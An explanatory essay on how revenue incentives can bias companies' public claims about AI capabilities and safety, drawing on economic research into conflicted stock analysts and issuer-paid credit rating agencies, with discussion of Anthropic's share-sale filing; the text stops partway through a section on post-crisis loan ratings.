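# Commercial incentives and the reliability of public claims about AI capabilities and safety

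## How can a company's revenue affect what it says about its AI?

Companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) are the main source of public information about what their systems can do and how safe they are. They also earn more when customers and investors believe the systems are capable and safe. This is a conflict of interest, because the companies owe the public an accurate judgement but can gain from giving a different one. Finance has had the same problem for decades. Stock analysts at investment banks judge companies whose business the banks want, and credit rating agencies take fees from the borrowers they rate. Economists have measured how accurate these analysts and agencies have been, and their findings give some basis for thinking about AI.

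A conflict of interest is an incentive, whether or not anyone acts on it. Mehran and Stulz (2006), in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*, object to definitions in which the conflicted party has already betrayed somebody. A firm may hold back because its reputation is worth more than a misleading statement would bring in. Its customers may also know about the temptation and pay less accordingly, in which case the firm bears the cost. It therefore takes data to tell whether a given conflict does harm. Neither safeguard is automatic, though. Customers can discount a claim correctly only if they know roughly how inflated it is. And according to Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, reputation restrains firms least in a boom, when buyers are trusting, which is a concern for AI in 2026.

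### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test) or an error rate. A safety claim is about how likely the system is to cause harm or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that train the models, make both kinds of claim, usually when they release a model. Some also publish risk reports, in which they discuss their models' dangers at length and explain why they judge those dangers acceptable. Vendors who build products on AI advertise accuracy figures, and executives give forecasts in interviews.

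Third-party evaluators test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Some charge the developer. Others rely on grants or public money, but even these usually need the developer's permission to examine a model before release. Several US bills would have government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers.

Each of these speakers gains something by being believed. Customers buy the product, and investors invest on better terms. Regulators who think the safeguards are adequate ask for less, and talented recruits may choose the company they think has the best model or the strongest ethics. Executives generally hold shares, so they benefit when the company's value rises. An evaluator who pleases the developer may get another contract or access to another unreleased model.

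Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both offers stock and states its commitment to AI safety on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US companies file this document before they first sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's pace, so the company is counting on far higher sales. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

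A company can also have a financial reason to disclose risks, because US securities law lets investors sue over a material risk that it left out. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan put the discussion of risks at about 94 pages out of roughly 300. Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the company had played the danger down quite a lot to sound like a normal business. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, disputed the company's safety branding outright.

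Both criticisms are judgements about wording and conduct from people with firm views on AI risk, and nobody can yet test them against an outcome. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US markets, has not judged whether the document is accurate, and Anthropic had to say so on the cover. The company does have an internal check, a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

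### Why users seldom pay for checking

Customers who doubt a company's claim about its AI could pay someone to check it, but few do, mostly because the test would cost any one of them more than it would save. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $200,000 and would save each of 1,000 business customers $1,000 in bad purchases. The test is worth $1 million to the customers together, five times its cost, but a single customer who ordered it would spend $200,000 to save $1,000. If the result got out, the other 999 would have it for free, so each customer waits for someone else to order the test. This free-rider problem affects any information that people can pass on once it exists.

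Credit rating agencies faced this problem early. A credit rating is a published grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is a loan that investors can trade. On the scale of Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three big agencies, AAA means an extremely strong capacity to pay and D means the borrower has defaulted. John Moody published the first public ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in printed manuals. This arrangement, in which users pay for the ratings, is called investor-pays.

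Around 1970, credit rating agencies switched to issuer-pays, in which the borrower issuing the debt (the issuer) chooses and pays the agency, and everyone else reads the rating free. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, thinks the photocopier was a likely cause, because it let investors copy a ratings manual instead of buying one. White adds that nobody has explored the reasons thoroughly. Another likely cause is that regulators had tied banks' bond purchases to ratings, so borrowers needed a rating and would pay to get it. Bush points out that even a ban on copying could not stop the information in a rating from reaching non-subscribers, because subscribers' trades move the bond's price and other investors can learn from the price.

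Issuer-pays had advantages. Small investors got the ratings at the same time as large ones, and borrowers showed the agencies confidential information that they couldn't get before. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) compares the two models theoretically and finds investor-pays better only if the free-rider problem can be overcome. If it can't, agencies do too little rating.

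Anyone can read a benchmark score once it is posted, and the developer is often the only party whose sales the score affects enough to cover the cost of the test. The developer can also provide access to a model before release, which a customer cannot. So unless a government or charity chooses to pay for testing, the developer tends to pay, and it has the strongest preference about the result.

### Why stock analysts and rating agencies make a useful comparison

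A sell-side analyst is a stock researcher at a brokerage or investment bank whose forecasts and recommendations go to investors. As Mehran and Stulz observe, these readers too mostly do not pay for the work directly. Large investors can judge an analyst's report, and could write their own if they had to. A typical small investor could do neither, and often sees only a "buy" recommendation in a news item that leaves out the caveats and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

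The bank may earn large fees by underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors. An analyst who covers a company that their bank underwrites is called an affiliated analyst. For example, Anthropic lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on the cover of the filing for its share sale, so an analyst at either bank who later rated the stock would be affiliated.

Earnings forecasts and credit ratings are useful to study because people make them repeatedly, and researchers can check them against the earnings a company later reports or whether a bond defaults. According to White, Moody's alone maintained ratings on almost a million bond issues in 2011, with about 1,250 analysts and supervisors, although many of those issues came from the same governments and shared a single assessment. Researchers can also compare ratings under different payment arrangements, because agencies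 moved from charging investors to charging bond issuers, while at least one, Egan-Jones, kept charging only investors.

Claims about AI are much harder to check against outcomes than financial forecasts and ratings, because developers replace their models within months and a claim that a catastrophe is unlikely may never be clearly tested. Financial analysts and rating agencies are also separate from the companies they judge, whereas a developer publishing its own test results is more like a borrower writing its own rating. The evidence from finance therefore applies most directly to outside evaluators of AI, and should be applied with more caution to developers' own claims.

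### Three routes from money to error

The obvious way is deliberate distortion, where someone knows the accurate answer and gives another one. The US government accused S&P of this in February 2013, when it sued the company for fraud over its ratings of mortgage-related securities between 2004 and 2007. Intent is hard to establish from the outside. Mehran and Stulz discuss analysts who told the public to buy stocks that they were selling from their own accounts. Those analysts may have disbelieved their advice, but they may also have needed cash or had too much of their savings in one company.

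Commercial incentives can also make a company's claims less accurate by selecting for people who sincerely hold the favourable view. People who find a new technology promising apply to work on it, managers promote those whose enthusiasm suits the business, and doubters leave or never apply. Suppose that honest opinions follow a bell curve and a company hires only from the more optimistic half. The average opinion inside the company will then be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average outside (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average), although nobody has changed their mind or lied. Mehran and Stulz mention a milder version in banking, where a bank's whole organisation tends to be excited about a share offering that it leads. In an AI company, the same process could raise estimates of what a model can do and lower estimates of its dangers. Penalties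 for lying would do little to prevent this, since everyone involved believes what they say.

Selecting results or checkers can bias a company's public claims even when everyone who does the checking is unbiased. The company gets several assessments, or approaches several assessors, and publishes only the most favourable assessment. The ratings industry calls this shopping, and its effect can be calculated exactly under simple assumptions.

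Suppose three honest raters each give a rating equal to the truth plus an independent error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). If the issuer publishes the highest of the three ratings, it will be too high by about 0.85 notches on average. With two raters, it will be too high by about 0.56 notches on average.

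With two raters, the higher rating equals the midpoint plus half the gap between the two. The midpoint is right on average, so the higher rating is too high by half the average gap. Two such ratings differ by 2/√π notches on average, or about 1.13, which makes the higher one too high by 0.56. With three raters, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, which averages 1.69 notches. On average, the highest rating is as far above the truth as the lowest is below it, so the highest is too high by half of 1.69, or 0.85.

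The inflation grows with disagreement among raters. It doubles to 1.7 notches if each rater's errors are twice as large, and disappears if the raters agree perfectly, because the issuer then has no higher rating to choose. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect to explain why issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s but inflated ratings appeared only much later. They proposed that assets had become more complex, so honest ratings differed more and shopping for the highest one became profitable.

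Shopping inflates ratings less when raters share mistakes. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each rater's error comes from a source common to all three, such as the same faulty data, the inflation drops to about 0.60 notches, though the common mistake itself remains. More attempts increase the inflation. The best of ten independent tries exceeds the truth by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, and a developer gets a lift of that size by privately testing ten equally good versions of a model on a public leaderboard and revealing the top score. Readers could subtract the expected lift if they knew the number of tries, but they can't tell from a single published score whether it was the only one.

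### Bias and accuracy

Bias is error that leans one way on average, while accuracy is how close judgements come to the outcome. They are easy to confuse, but a reform can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose two evaluators estimate what share of a set of office tasks each of four AI models can complete.

| Model | True share | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 60% |
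| 2 | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 75% | 55% |

Suppose two evaluators each score four AI models. Evaluator A is biased and scores every model five points too high. Evaluator B has no bias, because the errors of plus 20, minus 20, plus 15 and minus 15 cancel out, but B's estimates miss by 17.5 points on average. A buyer choosing among the models does better with A, who ranks all four correctly, than with B, who puts the weakest model second and the strongest third. A rule that bars A from talking to the developers might remove A's bias, but also the inside knowledge that kept A's errors small, leaving A as inaccurate as B.

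Averaging the estimates of a hundred evaluators like B, whose mistakes were independent, would give nearly the right answer, while the average from a hundred evaluators like A would still be five points too high.

Ratings shopping can introduce bias without reducing accuracy, at least as measured by the square root of the average squared error. In the earlier example, a single honest rater has an error of one notch. The higher of two honest ratings also has an error of exactly one notch, because it is 0.56 notches too high on average but varies less from case to case. A researcher who looked only at the size of errors would miss the bias. If the issuer publishes the highest of three ratings, the error rises to 1.13 notches. If it published the average of all three instead, the error would fall to 0.58 notches, with no bias.

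## Did investment-banking revenue make stock analysts too optimistic?

Analysts whose banks earned fees from a company recommended its stock too readily, but their forecasts of its next earnings were about as accurate as other analysts'. Most of the evidence comes from the United States in the 1990s, when much of an analyst's pay could depend on those fees. Economists still disagree about how much of the optimism was deliberate and how well investors recognized it.

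### How banks paid their analysts

An analyst's pay depended mainly on reputation and revenue. *Institutional Investor* magazine measured reputation each year by asking more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts on stock picking, earnings estimates, written reports and overall service. Only the first two have much to do with being right. Underwriting was the revenue that banks could most easily trace to an analyst. Analysts who helped win underwriting business typically got bonuses two to four times as large as those who didn't, according to *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999).

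Companies cared about research when they chose a lead underwriter, the bank that runs a share sale. Few investors have heard of a company that is about to sell shares for the first time, and its executives expect coverage by a well-known analyst to help its share price. In surveys of executives who took companies public in the 1990s, about 75% said that the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in their choice. A favourable report afterwards might also help the bank win the company's next share sale. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, described a policy "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

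But an underwriter also examines a company closely before selling its shares, so its analyst may know things that outsiders don't and give better advice. Michaely and Womack wanted to find out which effect was larger.

### The share offerings of 1990 and 1991

A study of 391 US companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991 examined the recommendations analysts made in the first year of trading. US rules barred underwriters from commenting on a new stock's value for 25 days after the sale (the quiet period). Other analysts usually waited too, so both groups began making recommendations at about the same time. In the month after the quiet period, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms. Only three of the 360 recommendations were to sell, and none came from a lead underwriter.

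Over the full year, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 112 buy recommendations and other analysts issued 102. The table shows the stocks' average return minus the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Lead underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

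The first row suggests that underwriters' analysts recommended a client's stock when it needed support. The second suggests that investors trusted them less, although the gap of 1.7 percentage points is only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. If investors had fully discounted the advice, the two groups of stocks should have performed about equally well afterwards, but they ended the year 18.4 percentage points apart.

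The gap was larger over two years. The 63 stocks that only their own underwriter recommended lagged similar companies by 18.1% on average, counting from the offering price, while the 44 that only other analysts recommended beat theirs by 45.0%. The medians were even further apart, at −51.9% and +23.1%, so a few big winners did not cause the difference. Still, these are small groups from a single two-year period, and an investor couldn't have traded on the comparison, because nobody knew which group a stock would be in until the end of the first year.

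Perhaps the banks that underwrote the most shares simply had worse analysts. To check, Michaely and Womack compared each of 14 brokerage firms with itself. They looked at how stocks performed after the firm recommended its own underwriting clients, and then at how stocks performed after it recommended companies that another bank had taken public. A firm whose analysts were bad at valuing new companies should do badly on both. At 12 of the 14, however, the recommended clients did worse than the recommended non-clients. If underwriting made no difference, each firm would be like a coin toss, and 14 tosses give 12 or more heads only about 0.6% of the time. (The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because the firms were covering many of the same stocks.)

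This test rules out a general lack of skill, but it doesn't show that anyone was lying. A company may choose the bank that values it most highly, and that bank's analyst is likely to have sincerely overestimated it. An analyst who has spent months preparing a sale may also grow attached to the company. Either could make the same bank judge its clients less accurately than it judges other companies.

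### Why earnings forecasts suffered less

The evidence of bias was weaker for affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts than for their recommendations. In the earlier research that Michaely and Womack review, Dugar and Nathan (1995) found that affiliated analysts were more optimistic but that their earnings forecasts were on average as accurate as other analysts'. Inside knowledge may have made up for the bias. Lin and McNichols (1997) looked at public companies that were selling more shares. The underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations, but their earnings forecasts were not significantly higher. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (1997) did find significantly more optimism in affiliated analysts' long-term forecasts, and the stocks those analysts covered were the most overpriced.

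The time horizon accounts for much of the disagreement. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, report from a companion study that conflicts of interest affected analysts' long-term growth projections but not their short-term earnings forecasts. They suggest that analysts are wary of inflating short-term forecasts because the company's next quarterly report will expose the error. Long-term projections give them more leeway, and a "buy" recommendation has no set date when it can be proved wrong. By the same reasoning, AI companies have the most room for optimism in claims that nobody can check soon.

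Company managers like "buy" recommendations, but shortly before an earnings announcement they tend to steer analysts towards a lower earnings forecast so that the company can beat it.

Analysts could be biased even at firms that did no investment banking. They needed access to company managers, and Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that they biased their earnings forecasts to keep it, whether or not their employer did any investment banking. Brokerages also earn commissions when clients trade, which favours bullish advice because far more investors can buy a stock than already own it and can sell. Agrawal and Chen cite Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), who found that analysts at firms with both banking and brokerage businesses were less optimistic than those at brokerages with no banking business.

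### Telling deliberate optimism from sincere optimism

Michaely and Womack described their results to 31 finance professionals and asked whether sincere overvaluation or a strategic wish to protect client relationships explained them better. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the strategic explanation, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had some reason to prefer the other answer. The poll was small, and press stories about biased analysts may have influenced the replies.

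*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) uses a cleverer method, based on the fact that managers like high recommendations and earnings forecasts they can beat. Suppose most analysts rate a stock "hold" and expect earnings of $2.00 a share. An analyst who is sincerely optimistic about the company should rate it "buy" and forecast more than $2.00. An analyst who wants to please its managers would rate it "buy" but forecast less, say $1.90.

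They therefore compared recommendations and annual earnings forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same stock on the same day, measuring each against the consensus. Unaffiliated analysts with more optimistic recommendations also had slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the link was not statistically significant. But affiliated analysts with the most optimistic recommendations had significantly lower forecasts.

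Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) explained in a draft of the same paper that high recommendations paired with low forecasts are evidence of strategy, but high recommendations paired with high forecasts don't prove sincerity, because an analyst may believe in a company and still exaggerate. An analyst can also produce the suspicious pattern innocently, by expecting a poor year followed by excellent ones. It is less clear why analysts would expect this more often of their own banks' clients.

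An analyst who had paired an optimistic recommendation with a less optimistic forecast on a stock was also more likely to do so the next time, with a 62% chance compared with 49% for an analyst who had not. These chances were almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts with the same history, so knowing who underwrote a stock would not identify all the analysts who behaved this way.

*Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which favourable recommendations did not help banks win business. This counts against the idea that affiliated analysts were optimistic only because companies hire banks that already like them, since favourable recommendations should then have helped. It also means that banks may have gained little business from their analysts' optimism. Agrawal and Chen mention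 one exception, in which optimistic recommendations helped banks win a secondary role in deals that a commercial bank led.

### Whether investors were misled

In 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion over charges of biased research. Regulators assumed that many investors had taken the firms' advice at face value. Agrawal and Chen doubted this and tested it on 110,493 recommendations that 4,089 analysts made between 1994 and 2003.

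The study measured conflict by the share of an employer's revenue that came from investment banking. This avoids the problem of companies choosing banks whose analysts already favor them, because one analyst's opinion of one stock hardly changes a firm's total revenue. Analysts at firms that relied more on banking were slightly more optimistic. When banking's share of revenue was one standard deviation (about 12 percentage points) higher, the chance that an analyst's recommendation was above the consensus rose from about 25.8% to 27.3%. The measure probably understates the pressure in particular cases, since it treats a firm's biggest client the same as a company it has never dealt with.

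An investor who understands the conflict should respond less to an upgrade from a conflicted analyst and more to a downgrade, because the analyst had a reason not to issue it. Agrawal and Chen found both patterns in stock prices and trading volumes. Over the following year, recommendations from more conflicted analysts performed no worse than others. Investors discounted conflicted advice even during the stock bubble of the late 1990s.

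This seems to contradict Michaely and Womack, who found that affiliated analysts' recommendations did much worse over the following year, but the two samples differ a good deal. Michaely and Womack studied newly public companies and the banks that had just sold their shares, where the conflict of interest was strongest and investors had little other information. Agrawal and Chen averaged over stocks of all kinds, and their typical company was large and followed by about seven analysts.

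Market prices also don't show who was trading. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) separated large trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mostly by institutions, from small trades by individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as though they had lowered every recommendation by one step. Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Large traders also discounted affiliated analysts' recommendations more than unaffiliated analysts', while small traders treated both the same and earned abnormally low returns.

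The two findings are partly compatible, because institutions trade enough to move prices most of the way towards a sensible level. But if prices had adjusted completely, even a naive buyer would have paid a fair price and had no abnormal loss. The losses among small traders suggest that the correction was incomplete, and that the people least able to judge the advice lost money.

Analysts seem to have taken their audience into account. Ljungqvist and colleagues examined 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000 and found that the same analyst made more cautious recommendations on stocks owned mostly by institutions. Analysts also made more accurate forecasts for those stocks and revised their opinions sooner after a sharp price drop. Unlike individual investors, institutions could punish bad advice, because they voted in the *Institutional Investor* poll and decided which brokerages got their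 commissions.

### What optimism did for an analyst's career

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 firms from 1983 to 2000 to test whether brokerages favoured optimists. They had no salary data, so they tracked moves into and out of the ten most prestigious firms, where pay could exceed $15 million a year.

Both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. The least accurate tenth were 62% more likely than other analysts to drop from a top firm to a lesser one and 52% less likely to move up, while the most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, the tenth whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Moving up was rare, so being 90% more likely to do so meant a chance of a little over 5% a year instead of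 about 2.7%. Pessimistic analysts suffered no clear career penalty.

Banking relationships and the stock boom both seem to have weakened the reward for accuracy. When an analyst's firm had underwritten more of the stocks they covered, poor accuracy raised their chance of falling from a top firm by less, and optimism lowered it by more. Before 1996, being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of such a fall by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than for the main results. Hong and Kubik also note that optimists at lesser firms were moving up even though those firms did little underwriting, so the labour market seems to have valued people who could promote stocks in general.

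### Whether competition reduced the bias

A company can put pressure on one analyst more easily than on twenty. But it is hard to test whether wider coverage makes forecasts more honest, because analysts tend to cover stocks they already like, so popular stocks attract both more analysts and more optimism. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) avoided this problem by studying 15 brokerage mergers from 1984 to 2005. When two merging firms each had an analyst on the same stock, the combined firm usually kept only one, so the stock lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

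The mergers affected 948 stocks. Hong and Kacperczyk measured bias as forecast minus actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the share price. They compared the change in bias at these stocks with the change at similar stocks that the merger had not affected. The average stock had about 21 analysts and a bias of 2.7%, so earnings forecasts for a $50 share were about $1.35 too high. Losing one analyst raised the bias by 0.13 percentage points, or 6.5 cents on that share.

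The effect was much larger for stocks that few analysts covered. For stocks with five or fewer analysts at the start, losing one raised the bias by 0.78 points, which is 39 cents on a $50 share. With six to twenty analysts the increase was 0.17 points, and with more than twenty it was close to zero. Forecasts from analysts at unrelated brokerages became more optimistic by nearly as much, so the result can't be explained only by merging firms keeping their more optimistic analysts.

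Hong and Kacperczyk think that one independent analyst can make the others less biased. Their example is Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank's holdings of subprime mortgages could bankrupt it. Other analysts then reported the same bad news. Whitney could do this because analysts can cover a company without being asked. Borrowers, however, choose which credit rating agencies to hire, so competition among agencies may work quite differently.

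## Are credit ratings inflated when the borrower pays?

Credit rating agencies have given higher ratings when borrowers pay them. For company bonds in the 1970s, the increase was small, and the ratings may have become better at predicting default. The inflation did more harm in mortgage-related securities before the 2008 financial crisis, where agencies had more discretion and a few banks brought them much of their business. Regulators now suspect similar inflation in the ratings of private loans held by US insurers.

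### The gap between Moody's and S&P

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Photocopying had made it hard to sell ratings manuals, so the agencies wanted a new source of income. According to the policy magazine Regulation (2002), the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 made bond investors more worried about credit quality and issuers more willing to pay for a rating.

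For about four years, then, Moody's charged borrowers while S&P charged investors, and both often rated the same bond. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's, which charged borrowers throughout the study period, 1971 to 1978. They needed this benchmark because a recession and an oil shock changed how risky companies were, which could also have changed S&P's ratings after 1974. A change in a company's prospects should move both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them suggests that something changed at one of the agencies.

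When S&P charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the typical issuer $51,000 a year.

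S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because if S&P had just relaxed a scale it thought was stricter than Moody's, ratings on bonds with low expected fees should have risen too. The result for weaker credit is a little less persuasive, since a bond already rated AAA cannot go any higher.

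The experiment doesn't show which agency's ratings were accurate before 1974. S&P may have been accurate and then become too generous, or too harsh and then corrected itself. Telling these apart required looking at what later happened to the companies.

### Did the higher ratings predict default better?

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that the higher ratings were also more informative. The study covers the switch to charging issuers at both Moody's and S&P, and compares how ratings changed at agencies that charged issuers with how they changed at agencies that still charged investors.

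When the issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, it went on to earn higher profits, so the optimism had some basis. Bonsall also looked at the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for a bond. Dealers widen this spread when they fear that their customers know more than they do. Spreads were narrower where issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings differed, which suggests that the issuer-paid rating had made some private information public. Issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timelier predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones.

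Bonsall's explanation is that borrowers have more reason to show confidential budgets and plans to an agency they have hired and expect to hire again.

The default result is the strongest evidence of the three, because an agency cannot prevent a default by giving a company a high rating. But company bonds rarely defaulted in the 1970s, so the result probably depends on fairly few defaults.

Ratings can become more generous and more informative at the same time. Suppose an agency rates 200 companies that look the same from their published accounts. Half are sound, each with a 2% chance of default, and half are weak, each with a 10% chance.

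| Companies | Chance of default | Rating when investors pay | Rating when borrowers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sound companies | 2% | BBB | A |
| 100 weak companies | 10% | BBB | BBB |

When investors pay, the agency can't tell sound companies from weak ones, so it rates them all BBB, and 6% of BBB companies default. When borrowers pay, the sound companies show the agency their confidential plans and move up to A. The agency now also knows which companies are weak. An honest agency would lower them to BB, but this one leaves them at BBB to keep their business.

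The average rating has risen, and ratings now separate good risks from bad ones, which they didn't before. They are also inflated, because 10% of BBB companies now default, up from 6%. Jiang and colleagues' study and Bonsall's could both be right, since the first measured how high the ratings were and the second how well they sorted companies by risk.

This change helps investors who use ratings only to rank bonds, but hurts those who rely on what BBB used to mean. US regulations have encouraged that reliance. Bonds rated BBB or better (Baa or better on Moody's scale) count as investment grade, and since the 1930s US rules have restricted banks from buying bonds rated lower.

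### The rule that made ratings compulsory

Regulation changed in the 1970s too, along with who paid for ratings. In June 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held, and it counted ratings only from agencies it recognized. It recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch, a smaller rival, from the start, and few others ever joined them. Issuers now needed a rating from one of these agencies, whether or not investors thought the rating was any good.

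In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) blame this rule for a fall in the quality of Moody's ratings. They compared bonds that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with bonds it first rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and counted defaults up to the end of 1987. About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted, and the default rate for the later ones was 4.3 percentage points higher. The difference was smaller among bonds with the same rating, but still large. Companies just above the investment-grade line were especially likely to fall below it later, as one would expect if Moody's had been helping them stay above it.

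Although each grade came to stand for more risk than before, investors could still use Moody's ratings to tell which companies were riskier. Among the later bonds, a company rated Baa was 3.6 times as likely to default as one rated A, compared with 3.0 times among the earlier bonds.

Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so the change in fees cannot by itself explain a decline that began in 1975. But the two causes may have worked together. Moody's already had a reason to please issuers, and the SEC's rule made it less risky to do so, because investors could no longer punish a careless agency by ignoring it. The comparison is also imperfect, because many of the earlier bonds had already come through the recession of 1973 and 1974, whereas the later ones were new. The two groups may have differed in ways their ratings did not reflect.

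### Mortgage-related securities

When a company sells a bond, the rating agency has to judge the risks of the company's existing business, but the seller of a structured security can redesign the security until it gets the rating the seller wants.

A bank can pool many loans, such as mortgages, and sell claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all the tranches below it have lost everything. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is built the same way from a pool of bonds or loans. These pools often included tranches of earlier mortgage securities.

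The agency's main decision is how large the AAA tranche can be. Suppose that, according to its model, the top 65% of a $1 billion pool is safe enough to be rated AAA. If the agency's analysts raise this to 75%, the bank can sell another $100 million of securities as AAA, at a higher price. The cushion that protects AAA investors shrinks from $350 million to $250 million, and those investors may have no way of noticing.

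*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made adjustments of this kind. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the agency's model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA.

The agency later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. An adjustment can be legitimate, because analysts may know something that the model leaves out, but if that were the usual reason, these CDOs should have held up about as well as the rest. Shopping doesn't explain this evidence well either, because Griffin and Tang compared the agency's ratings with the output of its own model, not with the ratings of a competitor that the bank had turned down.

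Efing and Hau (2015) found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers of asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities that brought them more business, after allowing for differences in credit risk. The effect was stronger for complex deals and during the credit boom. The causation could partly run the other way, with banks returning to agencies that had rated them generously. Investors would get inflated ratings in either case, but the remedy might differ, because a ban on favouritism would not stop banks from choosing the most generous of several honest agencies.

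Structured securities had more downgrades than other types of bonds, even after researchers allowed for each bond's issue date, size and time to maturity, according to a comparison described in the Review of Finance. The issue date matters because banks sold many structured securities just before house prices crashed, and the crash would have led to many downgrades even if the ratings had been honest. The researchers thought conflicts of interest from the issuer-pays model were the most likely cause of the extra downgrades.

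In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the US Department of Justice, and Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. Both acknowledged that they had failed to follow their own standards when they rated these securities. According to the statements of facts, they had departed from their published methods without telling investors, and had avoided downgrading securities that were performing badly because downgrades might hurt their business. These admissions are stronger evidence of deliberate distortion than economists can usually get from ratings data alone.

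### Why a third competitor made ratings worse

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival, company bond ratings from Moody's and S&P went up, became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and predicted default less well. After the crisis, many people blamed the small number of agencies and hoped that more competition would make agencies careful, but these findings suggest the opposite.

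Competition made stock analysts more reliable because a company cannot stop an unfriendly analyst from covering it, but it made rating agencies less reliable because a borrower can take its fees to a more generous agency.

Some local governments did this openly. Bond Case Briefs (2014), a trade digest, reported that 11 municipal borrowers in the United States published only an S&P rating in June of that year, although they also had one from Moody's. S&P's rating was higher in all 11 cases. The Chicago Park District had dropped Moody's within the previous year, and Moody's rated it five steps lower than S&P did. S&P was rating municipal bonds more generously than Moody's at the time, so the chance of 11 out of 11 was considerably higher than the roughly 1 in 2,000 it would have been if each agency had been equally likely to give the higher rating.

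When an agency loses clients in this way, its managers can see which ratings lost business. If they want to keep their market share, they have a reason to relax their methods without being told to. Shopping by borrowers can therefore make agencies biased, even if their ratings were honest to begin with.

### Evidence from company loans after the crisis

The agencies argued that the failures before 2008 were confined to structured securities, which were unusually complex. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on ordinary company loans. They chose loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls, on a schedule the bank and borrower agree in advance.

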